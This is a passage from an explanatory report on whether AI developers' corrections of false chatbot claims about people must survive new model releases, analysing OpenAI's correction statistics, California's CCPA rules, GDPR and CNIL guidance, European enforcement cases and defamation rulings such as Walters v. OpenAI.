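| Remedy for a false answer | Removal from ChatGPT responses, or possibly correction under the European policy | Correction if technically possible |
| Evidence | Links to chats, detailed reasons, proof of identity | Name, email address, and the prompt, web addresses or a screenshot |
| Products these instructions cover | ChatGPT | Claude's consumer plans, with separate instructions for businesses and the API |
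| Commitment about later models | None stated | None stated |

Anthropic also says it may reuse training material for newer versions of its models. This matters for Holt because fixing the current Claude wouldn't remove a misleading article from that material. Anthropic doesn't link its training data to particular people, which limits its ability to find material about any one of them. If Holt knows which article caused the error, she should send its web address without waiting to be asked.

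The same policy describes testing each model against fixed sets of questions to measure its performance and safety, so the company already has the kind of procedure a correction register would need. The policy doesn't specify whether any of the questions come from complaints.

### A completion rate of 98.6%

According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024. It completed 75,560 of them (98.6%) in whole or in part and denied 1,066. Its average response time was less than 72 hours.

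These numbers probably have little to do with false claims in ChatGPT's answers. A correction request can also concern an account holder's own details, such as a misspelled name or an old email address, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two kinds. The only reason it gives for denying requests is that it may be unable to verify the account. That reason fits requests about account details much better, since someone like Holt may not have an account.

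If 1% of the correction requests, or 766, concerned the model's answers, OpenAI could have denied all of them and still published the same totals, because it denied 1,066 correction requests overall. Requests to remove false claims may also be among the 751,976 deletion requests, of which OpenAI denied 12,728.

The short average response time doesn't show how OpenAI handled every request. OpenAI could change an account or add a name to a filter within three days, but it couldn't retrain a large model that quickly. However, the average covers tens of thousands of requests, so a few hundred could have taken months.

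OpenAI doesn't report how many completed corrections later failed. For its figures to show whether corrections last, it would have to count the corrections it accepted to its models' answers, then report how many it retested after each new release and how many of those had failed. These totals wouldn't reveal anyone's name.

### California's rule that corrections must last

The clearest legal duty to keep a correction in place is in section 7023 of the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (California Privacy Protection Agency [CPPA], 2026). A business that accepts a correction must correct the information on its existing systems and "ensure that the information remains corrected". It must also instruct the companies that store the information on its behalf to do the same. The CPPA announced the approval of the updated regulations in September 2025, according to Inside Privacy (2025),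 and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

The agency, CalPrivacy, gives the example of a business that regularly buys personal data from a broker. After correcting a record, the business must make sure the broker's next delivery doesn't restore the old error. CalPrivacy's summary, *Things to Know Before 2026 CCPA Updates Take Effect*, repeats this example. Under the regulations, a business's measures to keep information correct are also a factor in whether it has complied.

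A new model version raises nearly the same problem. A developer that corrects its model and then collects the web again may pick up the same false article about Holt, just as the business receives the same error from its broker. In both cases the wrong data arrives after the correction, so the duty must extend beyond the systems as they were on the day of the complaint.

Under the rule on backups, a business may leave an error in an archived copy until it restores or next uses that copy. By analogy, a developer could leave a retired model uncorrected but would have to correct it before bringing it back into service.

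It is less certain whether the rule covers a chatbot's answers. In 2024, California's Assembly Bill 1008 amended the state's privacy statute to recognise that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that model weights can never contain personal information. But the right to correction concerns information that a business maintains, and a developer could argue that it doesn't maintain a criminal conviction its model makes up while answering. Holt could reply that a model that repeatedly produces the same accusation effectively contains it.

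A claim copied from a news article raises a different problem, because the statute excludes much publicly available information. The developer might argue that a guess isn't information it maintains and that a copied claim is public. If a court accepted both arguments, the right to correction would cover almost nothing, which is a reason to doubt that a court would do so. The rule's examples don't answer the question. The right also protects only California residents, so Holt would have to live there to use it.

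If the rule does apply, several of its other provisions would affect how a developer could respond:

- The business may delete the information instead of correcting it only if this doesn't harm the person or if the person consents. Blocking Holt's name could harm a politician who wants voters to find her, so the developer might need her permission.
- A business that calls a correction impossible or disproportionately difficult must explain why in enough detail for the person to understand. It can't just state that large language models are complex.
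- A business that never set up an adequate process for handling requests can't claim that a request takes disproportionate effort.
- If the false information came from someone else, the business must either name the source to the person or tell the source to correct it. This could work for a web page that a chatbot retrieved, but not for a guess.

The person can also ask to see the information again to confirm that the business has corrected it. One correct answer from a chatbot is weak evidence that the correction worked, so the developer would have to give Holt the results of a proper test.

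### Accuracy under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may also require corrections to last, through its general duty of accuracy, although it lacks California's phrase about information remaining corrected. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 19 requires the organisation to report the correction to everyone who received the data from it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

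The duty of accuracy applies for as long as the organisation uses the data. If a new model again calls Holt a fraudster, the developer can't rely on last year's correction alone. It would have to show that it took every reasonable step to prevent the error from recurring. Checking the new model before release seems a reasonable step, since the developer already knows about the claim and has a prompt that once produced it.

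CNIL, the French regulator, has given the most detailed guidance on how these rights apply to a model. It distinguishes between requests about the training data and requests about the model itself, and recommends that developers tell people which kind they have acted on. This could prevent a common misunderstanding, since a developer might truthfully tell Holt that it has corrected her data when it has only changed the training documents for a model that won't come out for another year.

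CNIL accepts that a developer may refuse a disproportionate request. It weighs the harm to the person against the computing, staff and money the company would need to comply. In one of its examples, a public figure wants accurate information about their official role removed from a model, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining would take so many resources. But CNIL also lists false accusations of criminal conduct among the harms that can justify a request. Although Holt is a public figure, her case is much closer to the false accusations.

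When retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL suggests output filters, provided the developer demonstrates that they are effective and that nobody can circumvent them. Taken literally, that standard is extremely demanding, and a regulator would probably have to accept a filter that works in ordinary use.

CNIL also recommends that developers of generative AI set up a procedure for querying a model with carefully chosen prompts to find out whether it has retained data about a person. People who complain can supply their own prompts. The procedure resembles the test for Holt described earlier, but it is meant for investigating a request when it arrives. CNIL does not ask developers to repeat the queries after every release, although they could reuse the same prompts. It does encourage them to publicise updates so that people can tell how far developers have met their requests.

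For models that anyone can download, Article 19 would require the developer to notify the people who have copies. CNIL recommends distributing data through an API where possible, or at least keeping a log of downloads. A newspaper that runs a chatbot on an old copy would learn from the notice that it may be defaming a councillor, though the notice wouldn't correct the copy.

CNIL's position depends on current technology. Once better methods of editing or unlearning exist, a developer could have to grant a request that it is allowed to refuse today. Developers should therefore record the corrections they refused as technically impossible, so they can reconsider them later.

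### The birth date that OpenAI said it couldn't correct

In April 2024 noyb filed the first important European complaint about a chatbot's inaccuracy with the Austrian data protection authority, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI told him that it was impossible to stop this. Max Schrems, the privacy activist who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure.

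OpenAI could block prompts that contained his name, but it said it couldn't block only his birth date without affecting all the other information about him. It later described the same limitation in other cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* called OpenAI's refusal disappointing but technically understandable. At the time, OpenAI had just added a form for removing personal data, with a warning that submitting it didn't guarantee removal.

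Calling the correction "impossible" was too strong. Researchers had been editing individual facts in open models for several years by then, and OpenAI could have put the right date in ChatGPT's instructions. But it would have been fair to say that no available method could correct facts about very large numbers of people reliably, without side effects and in every later version. Large numbers of edits to the weights would have been fragile, and a system prompt can hold only a limited number of birth dates.

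In another respect, the complaint was well chosen, because a birth date has one right answer, which the person can prove with a passport. Nobody has to balance correcting it against free expression. If a company can't correct a birth date, people may reasonably doubt that it can correct a complicated story about a council's invoices.

Regulators have not settled the question. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024 and concluded in September that it could not decide the case alone. A complaints unit of the Irish Data Protection Commission had the case by January 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in late 2025. The Irish regulator also leads Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case.

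### What happened to Italy's fine

Many cases end up in Ireland because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. When a company operates in several European countries, the regulator where it has its main European office takes the lead. OpenAI's main European office is in Dublin.

This rule also led a court to overturn the largest penalty against OpenAI in Europe. In November 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the whole order. The court held that the Italian authority should have transferred the case to Ireland, because the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin office in February 2024, nine months before the fine.

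The ruling doesn't help answer whether corrections must last, because none of the Italian charges was about accuracy or rectification. They concerned a data breach, the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks and OpenAI's failure to run an earlier information campaign. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) points out that the court left the merits open and expects the Irish regulator to take them up. *Establish, Then Escape?*, published on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of a gap in enforcement for the period when ChatGPT was launched.

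Other complaints did concern accuracy. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) mentions one that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik filed in Poland about invented details of his life. By March 2026, no European authority other than Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

The same article argues that regulators have still changed what companies do. Within weeks of a temporary ban in Italy in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. After pressure from the Irish regulator, Meta delayed training on public posts in Europe for almost a year, then went ahead with safeguards that included output filtering. A regulator could similarly press a developer to retest its corrections without first winning a case about whether the law requires retesting.

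Four Canadian regulators concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI had broken privacy laws in developing and deploying ChatGPT, and accuracy is one of the seven issues their joint report covers, according to PPC Land (2026). Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio* (2026) reports that a Milan court ordered Google to let people submit documents when they ask it to remove search results, and to give understandable reasons when it refuses. The Milan order doesn't cover AI answers, but someone in Holt's position would benefit from the same procedure.

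### What a complaint changes in a defamation case

Privacy law can force a company to correct a claim, and defamation law can make it pay damages. ChatGPT falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked it to summarise a real lawsuit about gun rights (Inforrm, 2026). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025, in the first major US ruling on a chatbot's false statement.

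The court gave three independent reasons. Riehl had seen several warnings and knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, so a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault under either the negligence standard or the stricter standard for public figures. He also couldn't recover damages, because Riehl was the only reader and had realised that the claim was false.

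A complaint mainly affects the question of fault. As an elected official, Holt would have to meet the stricter standard in a US court and prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI had probably never heard of her before she complained. It now has her documents, and if it accepts them, it knows that the accusation is false. Robby Starbuck uses this reasoning in his lawsuit against Google, which covers only statements that its products allegedly made after the company received his letters.

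A developer can know that a claim is false without knowing that its model will repeat it. A developer that corrected the claim, tested the result and missed a rare failure could argue that it was at most careless. One that never checked would have a weaker defence, and one that saw the model repeat the claim in a test and released it anyway would have a very weak one.

Developers could decide not to test whether a correction survives in a new model, because a failed test would be evidence against them. But skipping the test also carries legal risk, since US courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of recklessness. A company that has accepted a complaint about a crime its model made up would also find it hard to explain to a jury why it never checked its new model's answers about that person.

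A complaint helps less with the other two obstacles. On-screen warnings may still persuade a court that readers didn't take an answer as fact, although Inforrm questions whether this will last as people come to trust AI more. Holt would also have to prove harm, which in England and Wales means showing that the claim caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. That is difficult if only one person saw the claim and didn't believe it. Different users get different answers, so she can't easily find out how many people read the accusation, but the developer may be able to from its logs.

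### German courts and reworded claims

German law may offer people more protection. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. A company that hosts other people's statements usually becomes responsible for them only after someone alerts it, but a company that makes a statement itself can't rely on that rule, even if every article its AI used was accurate.

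German courts also generally treat a ban on a statement as covering later statements with the same essential content, even in different words. If Holt won an order against the claim that she had a fraud conviction, a chatbot reply saying she "went to jail over the invoices" would probably put the chatbot's operator in breach.

For chatbots, this is a more useful rule than a ban on exact words, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. Under this rule, a filter that blocks only the word "fraudster" wouldn't satisfy the order. But the ban would probably not cover an entirely new accusation, such as that Holt stole from a charity. In experiments, when fine-tuning erased an edit, the model often gave a different wrong answer, so Holt might have to go back to court for each new false claim.

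### The developers' objections

OpenAI's concern about free expression is legitimate. The official who went to prison could submit the same form as Holt and insist that the stories about his conviction were false. If OpenAI accepted every such request, dishonest politicians could hide true information about themselves before an election, and voters couldn't tell what was missing. A company that can't investigate disputed facts has good reason to ask for evidence and to refuse some requests.

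Under the California regulations, a business may refuse a correction request if it has a documented, good-faith belief that the request is fraudulent or abusive. It may also refuse a request that it denied within the previous six months, unless the person sends new evidence. CNIL also accepts that developers may refuse requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive.

However, these objections concern which corrections a company should accept. Once OpenAI has examined Holt's documents and agreed that she committed no fraud, it has settled the questions of free expression and abuse in her case, and releasing a new model doesn't reopen them. The California rule about repeated requests wouldn't stop her from complaining about a recurrence either, because it applies to requests the business denied.

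The remaining difficulty is technical, because nobody can guarantee that a language model will never produce a particular claim. A law that demanded such a guarantee would push companies towards blocking names or refusing to discuss private people at all.

Retesting is much more manageable. At the prices assumed earlier, 299 answers on each of four product surfaces, with search on and off, would cost about $24 per person for each release. Even if all 75,560 corrections that OpenAI completed in 2024 had concerned false answers, which is very unlikely, retesting them all would cost about $1.8 million per release, plus around 3,000 hours for people to read the false alarms. A small developer couldn't afford this, but it would also have far fewer complaints. Cost is a poor reason for a company with more than a billion users not to check.
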